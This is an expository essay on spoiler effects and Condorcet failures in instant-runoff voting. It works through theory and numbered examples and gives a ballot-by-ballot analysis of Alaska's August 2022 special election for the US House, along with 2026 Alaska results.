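# Spoiler effects in instant-runoff voting: when an honest ranking backfires

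## How an instant-runoff count works and what counts as a spoiler

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one person using ballots on which voters rank the candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials drop the candidate with the fewest votes, count each of those ballots for the next candidate listed on it, and repeat until somebody has a majority. Australians have elected their House of Representatives this way for over a century. In the United States, where most people call it ranked-choice voting, Maine has used it for state primaries and federal elections since 2018, New York City for its city primaries since 2021, and Alaska for general elections since August 2022.

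Supporters recommend instant-runoff voting (IRV) mainly as a remedy for a defect of plurality voting, in which each voter marks one name and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under plurality, a candidate with no hope of winning can draw votes from a stronger, similar one and so elect someone both groups of voters dislike. IRV fixes this problem. But in Alaska's first election under IRV, a 2022 special election for the US House, the Democrat Mary Peltola won even though the Republican Nick Begich would have beaten her one to one, as the mathematicians Graham-Squire and McCune found in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022). Begich was the first of the three main candidates to be eliminated. The details of the counting rule explain how IRV can fix the plurality problem and still produce this result.

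### The count

Under the Alaska Statutes' *General procedure for ballot count* (2023), each ballot counts as one vote for its "highest-ranked continuing candidate", meaning the highest-ranked candidate not yet defeated. In the first round, these are first-choice votes. A candidate who holds more than half of the ballots in play wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, each of those ballots transfers to the next remaining candidate ranked on it, and officials check for a majority again. Once only two candidates are left (the finalists), the one with more votes wins. If two candidates tie for last place, officials break the tie by lot, which according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Information* means tossing a coin, drawing a name or drawing straws.

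Voters don't have to rank every candidate, so some ballots end up ranking none of the candidates still in the count. These are called exhausted ballots. The statute's term is "inactive", which also covers some marking errors, such as giving two candidates the same rank. Officials exclude exhausted ballots when they calculate the majority, so the number of votes needed to win can fall from round to round.

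Alaska's US House race of November 2026 shows all of this with real numbers. Begich, by then the incumbent, faced Bill Hill, an independent; Eric Hafner, a Democrat serving a federal prison sentence; and Jim McDermott, a Libertarian. Before the official tabulation, *Newsweek* ran the count itself from the cast vote record, the file Alaska publishes of the rankings on every ballot its scanners read. Hanson, in *The Alaska Race That's Closer Than the First-Choice Numbers Suggest*, gave the transfers at each step, from which the running totals follow:

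| | Round 1 | Write-ins out | McDermott out | Hafner out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begich | 133,602 | 133,641 | 135,665 | 137,235 |
| Hill | 116,821 | 116,906 | 118,967 | 129,237 |
| Hafner | 21,798 | 21,821 | 22,737 | – |
| McDermott | 7,427 | 7,460 | – | – |
| Write-ins | 429 | – | – | – |
| Ballots in play | 280,077 | 279,828 | 277,369 | 266,472 |

Begich finished with 51.5 per cent of the ballots still being counted. The official count a few days later was almost the same, at 51.35 to 48.65 per cent, according to *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang 2026), written for FairVote, a group that campaigns for this voting method. But Begich's final total was only 49 per cent of the ballots counted in round one. A first-round majority required 140,039 votes, which Begich never reached. The number needed for a majority fell because more than 13,600 ballots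 dropped out during the count.

Most of the oddities of IRV arise because a ballot counts only for its highest-ranked surviving candidate. Officials look at a voter's second choice only after the first has been eliminated. In the 2026 House race, 250,423 ballots, about 89 per cent of those in round one, ranked Begich or Hill first. Both candidates stayed in to the end, so the lower rankings on those ballots did not affect the result. This did not hurt Begich's supporters, since Begich won, but Hill's supporters lost without having their second choices counted.

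Timing also matters because a ballot's second choice may already be out when its first choice is eliminated, and the ballot then skips to the third. A candidate whom many voters rank second gets no benefit from those rankings unless those voters' first choices are eliminated before that candidate is.

Ending an instant-runoff count once a candidate has a majority can leave some ballots untransferred, but transferring them could not change the winner. A candidate with more than half of the ballots in play cannot be last, and keeps every ballot already held, while the number in play can only shrink. On election night Begich was fewer than 1,100 votes short of a majority, and Hanson (2026), in *Forget the second Dan Sullivan. Eric Hafner was Alaska's bigger spoiler*, pointed out that McDermott's ballots might give him one and end the count with Hafner's 15,550 votes "stuck" on a losing candidate.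 That could have happened, but Begich would still have won if those votes had then been transferred. In that year's governor's race, the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won outright with 51.0 per cent of first choices, and when FairVote carried the count on to two candidates anyway, Huang reported that he won by 57.4 to 42.6.

### Candidates compared two at a time

A cast vote record can be used to work out how any two candidates would fare against each other alone, which the official count mostly does not show. A head-to-head contest takes every ballot, ignores all other candidates, and counts how many voters ranked each of the two above the other. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) define it the same way in *Split Cycle*, a paper proposing a new voting rule, and call the difference between the two counts the margin.

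Incomplete ballots need a convention, and Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, treat all the candidates a voter leaves off as tied for last. A ballot with only Begich's name on it therefore counts for Begich against Hill and against Hafner, and for neither candidate in Hill against Hafner. The voter may well have had a preference between Hill and Hafner, though, and not bothered to record it.

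A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, is a candidate who wins every head-to-head contest, and a Condorcet loser is one who loses them all. An election may have neither. If three voters rank the candidates A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so no candidate wins or loses every contest. Theorists call this a majority cycle.

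The last round of an instant runoff is a head-to-head contest between the finalists, so a Condorcet loser can never win under IRV, though one can win under plurality. In earlier rounds, each candidate's total depends on who else is in the race.

### Which losing candidates are spoilers

A spoiler is a losing candidate whose removal, with all rankings otherwise unchanged, would change the winner. In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2026) remove a candidate by striking the name from every ballot, moving the names below it up one place, and discarding any ballot that had no other name on it. They then count again.

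In their 2023 paper, Graham-Squire and McCune use a wider definition, counting an election as spoiled if removing any *set* of losers would change the result. This can make a difference only with four or more candidates, because with three, removing both losers leaves the winner unopposed. For example, if two losing candidates are similar, removing either one may transfer its ballots to the other and leave the result unchanged, while removing both would elect someone else. Under the wider definition, every election in which a Condorcet winner loses is spoiled, because the Condorcet winner would win if everyone else except the instant-runoff winner were removed.

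Holliday and Pacuit, by contrast, want a narrower test, which also requires that more voters prefer the spoiled candidate to the spoiler than the reverse. They add this condition because of majority cycles. Suppose A beats C by a single vote, B beats A by a larger margin, and C beats B by a still larger one. C has the best claim to the seat. If C wins, B is a spoiler on the plain definition, because A would win without B. But most voters preferred B to A, so Holliday and Pacuit don't think a voting rule ought to prevent this. I think the objection is sound for cycles. When a Condorcet winner loses, the extra condition makes no difference, because by definition a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the spoiler.

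Ordinary usage is looser than any of these, and "spoiler" usually means a minor candidate who takes votes from a major one. Hanson called Hafner a spoiler in this sense, noting that adding Hafner's first-choice votes to Hill's would have cut Begich's election-night lead from nine points to under two. Hafner is not a spoiler under the removal test, because removing Hafner's name from every ballot still leaves a last round of Begich 137,235, Hill 129,237. The test does not show how people would have voted had Hafner never been on the ballot. By the last transfer, 10,897 of Hafner's ballots ranked neither finalist, more than the 7,998-vote gap between them, and nobody knows how many of those voters would have picked Hill or stayed at home.

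In the Senate race on the same day, Republicans accused Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., a retired teacher, of running as a spoiler against the sitting senator, Dan S. Sullivan. Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, relayed a *New York Times* report that people working with Peltola's campaign had been involved in recruiting the teacher and other "potential spoilers", which the campaign denied. Peltola won with 50.1 per cent of first choices. Removing a losing candidate would have left her with all of those votes, so the teacher was not a spoiler on the removal test. Nor did all his voters prefer the senator to Peltola. Huang reports that 34 per cent of their ballots would have ended up with Peltola and 23 per cent with the senator. Percival (2026), in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, had warned a few days earlier against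 adding the two Sullivans' votes together.

FairVote rejects the removal test altogether. In *Defining the spoiler effect*, Hutchinson uses the term only for cases where a majority bloc splits its votes among several candidates and so lets a minority bloc win. Hutchinson argues that in every electoral system, who wins depends on who runs. In Hutchinson's view, the removal test is really the economist Kenneth Arrow's condition of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which no ranked rule can satisfy along with Arrow's other requirements.

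Hutchinson is right that some exposure to spoilers is unavoidable, and Brubach and colleagues agree that it is virtually impossible for any reasonable rule to be spoiler-proof. But the test counts only cases where removing a losing candidate would change the winner. Whatever the effect is called, these cases hurt the voters whose candidate lost as a result, and voting rules differ greatly in how often they produce them.

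### The case that instant runoff solves

The standard example of a minor spoiler is Florida in the presidential election of 2000, a plurality contest. Holliday and Pacuit give the totals as 2,912,790 for George W. Bush, 2,912,253 for Al Gore and 97,488 for Ralph Nader of the Green Party. Bush won by 537 votes. Without Nader in the race, even a small net preference for Gore among Nader's voters would have reversed the result, and Holliday and Pacuit think it reasonable to assume there was one.

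The same thing in miniature, with 100 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49 | Right | |
| 48 | Left | |
| 3 | Green | Left |

Under plurality, Right wins with 49 of the 100 votes. If Green withdraws, Left wins by 51 to 49, so Green is a spoiler. The three Green voters help elect their least favorite candidate by voting for their favorite.

Under IRV, nobody has the 51 votes needed to win in the first round. Green has the fewest votes and is eliminated, its three ballots pass to Left, and Left wins by 51 to 49. Left would also have won if Green had never run, because eliminating the first candidate leaves the ballots exactly as they would have been without that candidate. A candidate in last place on first choices can therefore never be a spoiler under IRV, however close the race.

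A Green voter's ballot counts in the final round only if the voter ranks a second choice. If two of the three Green voters rank only Green, the final round is a 49–49 tie. If all three do, their ballots are exhausted and Right wins 49 to 48.

Advocates mean this when they say that IRV ends spoilers. Supporters from Maine and Alaska, writing in The Fulcrum with the 2024 presidential race in mind, said the two states had "figured out the 'spoiler problem'". They are right about a candidate like Nader or a Green with 3 per cent of the vote. The claim does not cover a third candidate with enough first choices to outlast a rival who would have done better against the eventual winner.

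## How the order of elimination decides the winner

An election with 100 voters shows how a strong third candidate can spoil an IRV count:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 | Left | Centre | Right |
| 34 | Right | Centre | Left |
| 13 | Centre | Left | Right |
| 12 | Centre | Right | Left |

No candidate has the 51 first choices needed to win outright. Centre has the fewest, 25, and is eliminated. Thirteen of Centre's ballots go to Left and twelve to Right, so Left wins by 54 to 46.

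Centre finishes third, yet it is the Condorcet winner, meaning it would have beaten either finalist head to head. Against Left, Centre has its 25 first choices plus all 34 ballots that put Right first, and wins by 59 to 41. Against Right, Centre adds Left's 41 ballots to its own 25 and wins by 66 to 34.

With exactly these rankings, the seat depends on who goes out first:

| First out | Last round | Winner |
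| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | Left 54, Right 46 | Left |
| Right | Centre 59, Left 41 | Centre |
| Left | Centre 66, Right 34 | Centre |

The first row shows what is usually called a centre squeeze, in which a broadly acceptable candidate is eliminated early because rivals on both sides take the first choices. Right is the spoiler here. If Right's name were removed from every ballot, 34 ballots would move to Centre, who would win with 59. With Right in the race, those 34 voters rank the candidates sincerely and get Left, their last choice.

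### Where the ballots go

A ballot that moves goes to the highest-ranked candidate still in the count, so it can't go to a finalist whom the voter ranked below another surviving candidate. IRV therefore never transfers the Right voters' ballots to Left, though people sometimes describe this outcome that way.

Right's 34 ballots stay with Right through both rounds, and in the last round they count against Left. Left wins because the 13 ballots that rank Centre first and Left second transfer to Left when Centre is eliminated. Right's voters contribute to that result in the first round, when their ballots keep Right nine votes ahead of Centre.

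Rankings below either finalist on a ballot don't affect the outcome, as Morton (2025) proves in *The Australian Vote*, a defence of the system by a long-time student of Australian elections. In the example, this applies to the 75 ballots that rank Left or Right first. If those voters had ranked only their first choice, the count would still be 41, 34 and 25, then 54 to 46. But Centre would now lose head-to-head to Left by 25 to 41 and to Right by 25 to 34, making it the Condorcet loser. The cast vote record is therefore needed to tell whether Centre is the strongest or the weakest of the three, because the round-by-round totals are the same in both cases.

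### Three candidates: exactly when IRV misses the Condorcet winner

Ignoring ties, in a three-candidate race with a Condorcet winner, IRV elects someone else if and only if the Condorcet winner has the fewest first-choice votes. McCune and Wilson (2026) state this in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, and the proof is short.

No rival of the Condorcet winner can have a majority of first choices. If one did, more than half the voters would rank that rival above the Condorcet winner, who would then lose their head-to-head contest.

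If the Condorcet winner does not have the fewest first choices, IRV elects that candidate. A Condorcet winner with a majority of first choices wins at once. Otherwise, IRV eliminates one of the two rivals, and the Condorcet winner beats the other in the last round, because a Condorcet winner wins every head-to-head contest.

Suppose instead that the Condorcet winner has the fewest first-choice votes. No rival has a majority, so the count doesn't stop in the first round. The Condorcet winner is eliminated, and somebody else wins.

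Exhausted ballots do not upset the argument, because they count for neither finalist in the last round or in the head-to-head comparison.

In a three-candidate race, the candidate with the fewest first choices cannot have more than a third of them, so a Condorcet winner with more than a third survives the first elimination and wins. A Condorcet winner with less than a third loses only if both rivals have more first choices. If Left has 45 per cent, Centre 30 and Right 25, for example, Right is eliminated and Centre, the Condorcet winner, beats Left. In Alaska's August 2022 special election, the Condorcet winner, Begich, had the fewest first choices and was eliminated, as Clelland (2023) confirms in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*.

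The theorem also explains why people who agree on the arithmetic disagree about the squeeze. In every three-candidate race where IRV and a Condorcet rule pick different winners, the Condorcet rule elects the candidate with the fewest first choices. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, suggest that the public might resist such a result, seeing it as a win for "the candidate with the fewest votes".

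Morton goes further and denies that the squeeze is much of a fault. The argument is that IRV is designed to weigh both how voters compare candidates and how many voters put each candidate first, and Centre did badly on first choices. Morton adds that the squeeze "in no way resembles" the damage a spoiler does under plurality.

That last claim is hard to accept. Right keeps 34 ballots away from Centre, and together their supporters outnumber Left's by 59 to 41. Nader plausibly did the same to Gore, on a smaller scale, in Florida in 2000. The main difference is that a plurality spoiler can be tiny, whereas an IRV spoiler in a three-way race must have more first choices than the candidate it hurts. Morton's case for counting first choices as evidence of real support is stronger, but it is a judgement about what an election should measure, and Right's voters are still worse off.

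### Four or more candidates

With a fourth candidate, only half of the three-candidate result survives. A Condorcet winner with the fewest first choices still goes out first and loses. But one who starts well ahead of the last-placed candidate can lose too, because transfers among the others can lift two rivals past. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, constructed a race in which the Condorcet winner begins in first place. Five candidates run from left to right, and each voter ranks them by closeness. With one choice of positions that fits their construction, the percentages run like this:

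| | Far Left | Left | Centre | Right | Far Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 30 | 35 | – |
| Round 3 | – | 35 | 30 | 35 | – |

Far Right's ballots go to Right and Far Left's go to Left, because those are the nearest candidates. Centre's total doesn't change, so it falls from first place to last and is eliminated.

A Condorcet winner can also have no first choices whatever. Morton gives this example, in which C is everybody's second choice:

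| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | A | C | B | D |
| 35 | B | C | D | A |
| 25 | D | C | B | A |

Head to head, C beats A by 60 to 40, B by 65 to 35 and D by 75 to 25. But C has no first choices, so IRV eliminates it first. D is eliminated next, its ballots go to B because C is already out, and B beats A by 60 to 40. A is the spoiler, since without A, C would inherit 40 first choices and beat B. With three candidates, one with no first choices can't beat both of the others head to head, because one of the others would have a majority of first choices (or they would tie).

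Morton thinks passing over a candidate whom nobody ranks first is defensible, and points out that C's position is fragile. If 16 of D's 25 voters had preferred B to C, B would have been the Condorcet winner, and the count would not have changed.

The one-third bound also holds in a stronger form. Morton proves that a Condorcet winner who holds more than a third of all the votes at any stage of the count, counting first choices and transfers, always wins. While three or more candidates remain, the last-placed one has at most a third of the votes, so the Condorcet winner can't be last. This stays true in later rounds because candidates keep their votes until they are eliminated, and exhausted ballots only shrink the total. A rival can't reach a majority in the meantime, since that would mean beating the Condorcet winner one to one. The Condorcet winner therefore reaches the final two and wins.

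First choices alone often determine the finalists. If two candidates each have more first choices than all the remaining candidates combined, those two reach the last round regardless of lower rankings, because transfers among the others can't lift anyone past them. Left and Right met this condition in the 100-voter race, with 41 and 34 first choices against 25 for the rest. No pair met it in the five-candidate race, so the finalists depended on transfers.

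### When there is no Condorcet winner

If every candidate loses at least one head-to-head contest, there is no Condorcet winner, but an IRV election still has a spoiler. With three candidates in a majority cycle, exactly one beats the eventual winner head-to-head. That must be the candidate eliminated first, because the runner-up lost to the winner in the last round. If the runner-up were removed from the ballots, the first-eliminated candidate would face the winner alone and beat them, so the runner-up is the spoiler. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) gives the same rule for any number of candidates, provided that several losers may be removed at once.

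A Minneapolis council race in 2021 followed this pattern. McCune and Wilson report that after two minor candidates were eliminated, Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, Robin Worlobah had 2,879 and Cam Gordon had 2,800. Gordon was eliminated next, 79 votes behind Worlobah, who then beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037 in the final round. But Gordon would have beaten Worlobah head to head, and Arab would have beaten Gordon. Among these three, Arab was a spoiler, because Gordon would have won the seat if Arab had not run.

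It is doubtful that this counts against IRV, because whichever of the three won, a majority would have preferred someone else. Arab was not a spoiler under the narrower test that Holliday and Pacuit favour, because more voters preferred Arab to Gordon than Gordon to Arab. In a three-way cycle, no candidate counts as a spoiler under that test, because the runner-up always beats the candidate eliminated first head-to-head.

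### Voters and candidates on a line

Theorists usually study how likely a squeeze is by placing voters and candidates on a line from 0 (the far left) to 1 (the far right) and having every voter rank the candidates by distance. Leaving ties aside, the candidate nearest the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side, is then always the Condorcet winner. This result goes back to Duncan Black's work in the 1940s.

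With three candidates on a line, no voter ranks the middle one last. Centre therefore gets all of Right's ballots in a contest against Left, and all of Left's in a contest against Right. If each wing has less than half of the first choices, Centre would beat either one head to head, but it is still eliminated if it has the fewest first choices. The 100-voter example fits this pattern, since no ballot there ranks Centre third.

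If voters are spread evenly along the line, the middle candidate's share of first choices is half the distance between the two rivals. It makes no difference where between them the middle candidate stands, since a step to the left loses as many voters on one side as it gains on the other. Two cases show the effect:

| Left stands at | Centre at | Right at | First choices, per cent (Left, Centre, Right) | IRV winner |
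| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 30, 41, 29 | Centre |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 40, 21, 39 | Left |

When voters are evenly spread, Centre is most at risk from rivals who stand fairly close to it, because extreme rivals leave it plenty of voters in between.

Tomlinson and colleagues proved that when voters are evenly spread and at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner also stands there, however many other candidates run and wherever they stand. They call such an interval an exclusion zone.

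The proof uses the one-third rule again. When only one candidate remains inside the zone and there are still rivals beyond both ends, the rivals on opposite sides are more than 2/3 apart, so the inside candidate has more than a third of the votes and can't be last. Outside candidates must therefore be eliminated one after another until none are left on one side. The inside candidate is then nearer the middle than any remaining rival and has a majority.

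No smaller interval centred on 1/2 has this property. If two rivals stand at equal distances on either side of a candidate at 1/2, each just inside the zone, the middle candidate gets slightly less than a third of the first-choice votes and each rival gets slightly more, so the middle candidate is eliminated.

Plurality has no comparable protection. Tomlinson and colleagues show that a candidate at almost any position on the line can become the plurality winner if enough other candidates are added elsewhere. Under IRV, an extremist can win only if nobody stands in the middle two-thirds of the line. If five candidates take positions at random, the chance that the middle is empty is 1 in 243.

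This guarantee is loose, because a candidate at 0.2 counts as moderate even though four-fifths of the electorate is on one side. In the second row of the table, all three candidates are inside the zone, and the squeeze still happens. A Condorcet rule would always elect the candidate nearest the median. Tomlinson and colleagues also proved that, with up to four candidates and a symmetric electorate, the IRV winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner would have been. This can fail with five candidates, as in the race above, where plurality would have elected Centre but IRV elected a more extreme candidate.

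### A second dimension

Voters may also divide on something that doesn't line up with left and right, such as region or attitudes to the establishment. A single left-right line is then too simple a model, and the protection depends on it. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* that when voters are spread evenly over a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional box, IRV has no exclusion zone except the whole space. For any region around the centre that is smaller than the whole space, there is some set of candidates in which at least one is inside the region but the winner is outside it.

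The proof uses a chain of elections. A candidate at the exact centre loses the first, even though the centre beats every other position head-to-head. The winner of each election loses the next, and a candidate in a corner, the position that does worst head-to-head, wins the last. Any exclusion zone must contain the centre, so it must also contain each winner along the chain, including the corner, and a zone that contains the corner must contain every position.

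A second dimension hurts a central candidate because more rivals can surround it. On a line, Centre has at most two neighbours. If voters are spread evenly along a line of length 1 and a rival stands 0.4 away on each side, Centre still gets 40 per cent of the first choices. If voters are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, four rivals can stand 0.4 away to the north, south, east and west. Centre then gets 16 per cent, each rival gets 21 per cent, and Centre is eliminated first.

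The theorem proves that bad line-ups exist but does not show how often real candidates would form one. Two other findings limit its reach. The 2025 paper describes a two-dimensional electorate that does have an exclusion zone. It is a long strip with a large cluster of voters at one end and a smaller one at the other, and IRV can never elect anyone from the smaller end if a candidate stands elsewhere. The large cluster holds more than half the voters, so the zone protects a majority bloc more than moderates. The 2023 paper cites wide-ranging evidence that American political opinions are close to one-dimensional, in that a person's view on taxes or guns predicts their view on abortion or immigration quite well.

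### Polarised electorates

Moving voters outwards can matter as much as moving candidates. Suppose three candidates stand at 0.1, 0.5 (Centre) and 0.9 on a line from 0 to 1. If voters are spread evenly along the line, Centre gets 40 per cent of first choices and wins. Now suppose 40 per cent of voters are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, 40 per cent between 0.8 and 1, and the remaining 20 per cent in between. Centre then gets about 13 per cent of first choices and each rival about 43, so Centre is eliminated, even though it would beat either rival head-to-head.

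Tomlinson and colleagues worked out how far this can go in symmetric electorates. When voters cluster towards the middle, the exclusion zone covers all but the outermost sixth of voters on each side, so it narrows around the centre. When voters are sparser towards the middle, the zone extends towards the ends of the line and rules out fewer extremists. The effect reverses once more than a third of voters stand to the left of 1/4, with as many to the right of 3/4. IRV then cannot elect a moderate if both wings field a candidate.

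The one-third rule also explains the flip. The last candidate left on each wing has more than a third of the votes, so neither can be eliminated until every candidate in the middle is gone. In the electorate just described, no candidate from the middle third of the line can win if at least one candidate runs from each outer third.

In McCune and Wilson's simulations, IRV elected weak candidates more often when voters were polarised. They ran 100,000 three-candidate elections for each of several kinds of electorate and counted how often IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score, a points total based on every voter's full ranking. This happened in 1.7 per cent of elections when voters clustered around one point on a line and 8.9 per cent when they formed two separate camps. These weak wins tended to coincide with a centre squeeze. According to Atkinson and Ganz in *Ranked Choice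 Voting and Political Polarization*, however, polarisation pushes IRV towards both more and less representative winners, and which effect is stronger depends on how the electorate polarises.

### Ballots that stop short

All these models assume that voters rank every candidate. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) also assumed this in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, where they used simulated elections to argue that IRV is a poor remedy for polarisation. McCune and colleagues built similar electorates for every state from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. They drew four voters at random to be the candidates, ran the election, and repeated this 100,000 times per state.

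McCune and colleagues modelled two-camp electorates on a line of length 1. When every voter ranked all the candidates, the average IRV winner stood 0.142 from the median voter and the average Condorcet winner 0.101, so the IRV winner was about 41 per cent farther out. They then had voters leave off any candidate more than 0.26 away, a cutoff chosen to match how often Americans rank only one name. The averages became 0.148 and 0.144, a gap of 3 per cent. The gap was 6 per cent when some voters also stayed at home or misjudged where candidates stood.

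The average positions of IRV and Condorcet winners converged when ballots got shorter almost entirely because the Condorcet winners moved away from the median, while the IRV winners stayed roughly where they were. The two rules can still elect different candidates when their averages are similar. In one set of four-candidate Michigan simulations, they did so roughly 35 per cent of the time, although their winners were on average about the same distance from the median.

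The 100-voter race shows how short ballots have this effect. Centre beats Left by 59 to 41 only because 34 Right voters ranked Centre second. If 19 of them had ranked only Right, Left would beat Centre by 41 to 40 and become the Condorcet winner. Every round of the IRV count would be the same, but there would be no squeeze on the recorded ballots. The 19 voters might still have preferred Centre to Left, but the cast vote record would not show it.

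## The August 2022 Alaska special election, counted from the ballots

Don Young, a Republican, held Alaska's only seat in the US House from 1973 until he died on 18 March 2022. The state filled the vacancy with its first IRV election. Alaskans had adopted IRV in 2020 along with a new primary, in which candidates of all parties run on one list and the top four go on to the general election.

Forty-eight people ran in the special primary on 11 June. Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives special election in Alaska, 2022* lists the leaders as Sarah Palin, the former governor and 2008 Republican candidate for vice-president (27.0 per cent); Nick Begich, a Republican businessman whose grandfather held the seat before Young (19.1); Al Gross, an independent (12.6); and Mary Peltola, a Democrat and former state legislator (10.1). Gross withdrew nine days later and endorsed Peltola.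 The Peninsula Clarion's *Peltola makes history* reports that officials would not give his place to the candidate who finished fifth, the moderate Republican Tara Sweeney. So the 16 August ballot listed one Democrat and two Republicans. Donald Trump backed Palin, and the state Republican Party backed Begich.

### The ballots

Alaska published the cast vote record on 8 September. Graham-Squire and McCune sorted the ballots by ranking, Clelland did the same independently, and they arrived at identical totals:

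| First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Ballots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begich | Palin | Peltola | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | Palin | 15,467 |
| Begich | – | – | 11,290 |
| Palin | Begich | Peltola | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | Begich | 3,652 |
| Palin | – | – | 21,272 |
| Peltola | Begich | Palin | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | Begich | 4,645 |
| Peltola | – | – | 23,747 |

The table leaves out write-in candidates. It counts a ballot that ranks only two of the three candidates as ranking the missing candidate last. The total is 188,582 ballots.

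### The official count

Adding up the rows by first choice gives Peltola 75,799 votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. No candidate had the 94,292 votes needed for a majority, so Begich, who was 5,163 votes behind Palin, was eliminated.

Some accounts give lower first-round figures of 74,817, 58,339 and 52,536. These are the counts before officials eliminated the write-in candidates, a step charted in RCVis' *Alaska House of Representatives Special Election*. Of the 2,974 ballots that ranked a write-in first, 2,890 then went to one of the three named candidates and 84 went to none.

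| | Round 1 | Begich's ballots | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peltola | 75,799 | +15,467 | 91,266 |
| Palin | 58,973 | +27,053 | 86,026 |
| Begich | 53,810 | – | – |
| Ballots in play | 188,582 | | 177,292 |

Peltola won by 5,240 votes, with 51.5 per cent of the ballots that counted in the final round. The other 11,290 of Begich's ballots went to neither finalist. Ballotpedia lists 11,243 of them as exhausted and 47 as ballots on which the voter had given two candidates the same rank.

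Palin needed about 70 per cent of the Begich ballots that moved to a finalist, and got 64 per cent. She would probably have lost even if every Begich voter had ranked a second choice. If the voters who ranked none had divided as Begich's other supporters did, Peltola would still have won by roughly 2,200 votes.

### Begich against each rival

The official count compared only Peltola and Palin one to one. The table of ballots gives the other two head-to-head contests as well.

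Begich beats Peltola head-to-head, 87,859 to 79,451. His total is his 53,810 first choices plus the 34,049 ballots that ranked Palin first and him second. Peltola's is her 75,799 first choices plus 3,652 ballots from Palin's voters. Begich also beats Palin, 101,217 to 63,618, after 47,407 of Peltola's ballots go to him and 4,645 go to Palin.

| Contest | Winner | Loser | Margin | Ballots ranking neither |
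| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begich v Peltola | Begich 87,859 | Peltola 79,451 | 8,408 | 21,272 |
| Begich v Palin | Begich 101,217 | Palin 63,618 | 37,599 | 23,747 |
| Peltola v Palin | Peltola 91,266 | Palin 86,026 | 5,240 | 11,290 |

Begich won both of his head-to-head contests, by 52.5 to 47.5 per cent and by 61.4 to 38.6, so he was the Condorcet winner. Palin lost both of hers and was the Condorcet loser.

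Palin was also the spoiler. Striking her name from every ballot moves 34,049 of her votes to Begich and 3,652 to Peltola, and leaves 21,272 exhausted. Begich then beats Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451. Palin is also a spoiler on Holliday and Pacuit's narrower test. Begich was not a spoiler, because striking his name gives the actual second round, which Peltola won.

Begich's defeat was a "centre squeeze", even though he was a conservative Republican, because he was in the middle of the voters' rankings. Of the 132,273 ballots that ranked more than one of the three candidates, 62,874 put Palin last, 61,102 put Peltola last and only 8,297 put Begich last. He was in the same position as Centre in the 100-voter example.

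The winner depended on who finished second in the first round, and that contest was close. Rosenman and Liang (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*, simulated perfectly unbiased opinion polls by drawing random samples of various sizes from Alaska's cast vote record, 500,000 of each size, and running an instant runoff on each sample. In samples of fewer than about 50 voters, the most frequent winner was Begich, who finished last in the actual election. Palin often finished last by chance in small samples, and Begich then usually beat Peltola. In a two-candidate plurality race, the true winner is always the most likely to lead an unbiased poll of any size, so such a poll can't mislead in this way.

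### The voters whose ranking backfired

The 34,049 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third got their last choice. Their ballots stayed with Palin through both rounds, so their second choices were never counted. Clelland points out that voters in this position had often heard that they could safely rank their favourite first and still have their second choice counted if the favourite lost. But Palin lost in the last round, so there was no later count in which their votes could go to Begich.

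Their first-choice votes also kept Palin ahead of Begich, which eliminated the only candidate who would have beaten Peltola. Begich would have won if a small share of them, fewer than one in ten, had ranked him first instead.

Another 27,053 voters ranked Begich first, Palin second and Peltola last, and they also saw Peltola elected. Their ballots counted for Begich and then for Palin. But ranking Palin first would not have helped them, because she already had their votes in the final round.

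Peltola's supporters had their second choices ignored too, including the 47,407 who ranked Begich second. It did them no harm, since their favourite won.

The older rules might not have served Palin's voters any better. Under plurality, the same first choices would have elected Peltola. A Republican primary followed by a general election would probably have led to the same result, as Robinette argued in AllSides' *Consensus Voting Shows the Voters Preferred Nick Begich in Alaska's Special Election* (2022). Palin led Begich among voters who ranked a Republican first, and had led him by more in June, so she would likely have won the nomination and then faced Peltola alone.

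### How accurate the table is

Only part of the ballot table can be checked against the official report, which gives the first-choice totals and shows where Begich's ballots went. Officials never counted the second choices of Palin's or Peltola's voters. For those six rows, Graham-Squire and McCune read badly marked ballots using rules that reproduced the published totals, though they acknowledge that the official software might give slightly different figures. The record also omits ballots that officials counted only by hand, as the Alaska Division of Elections' *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022) explains.

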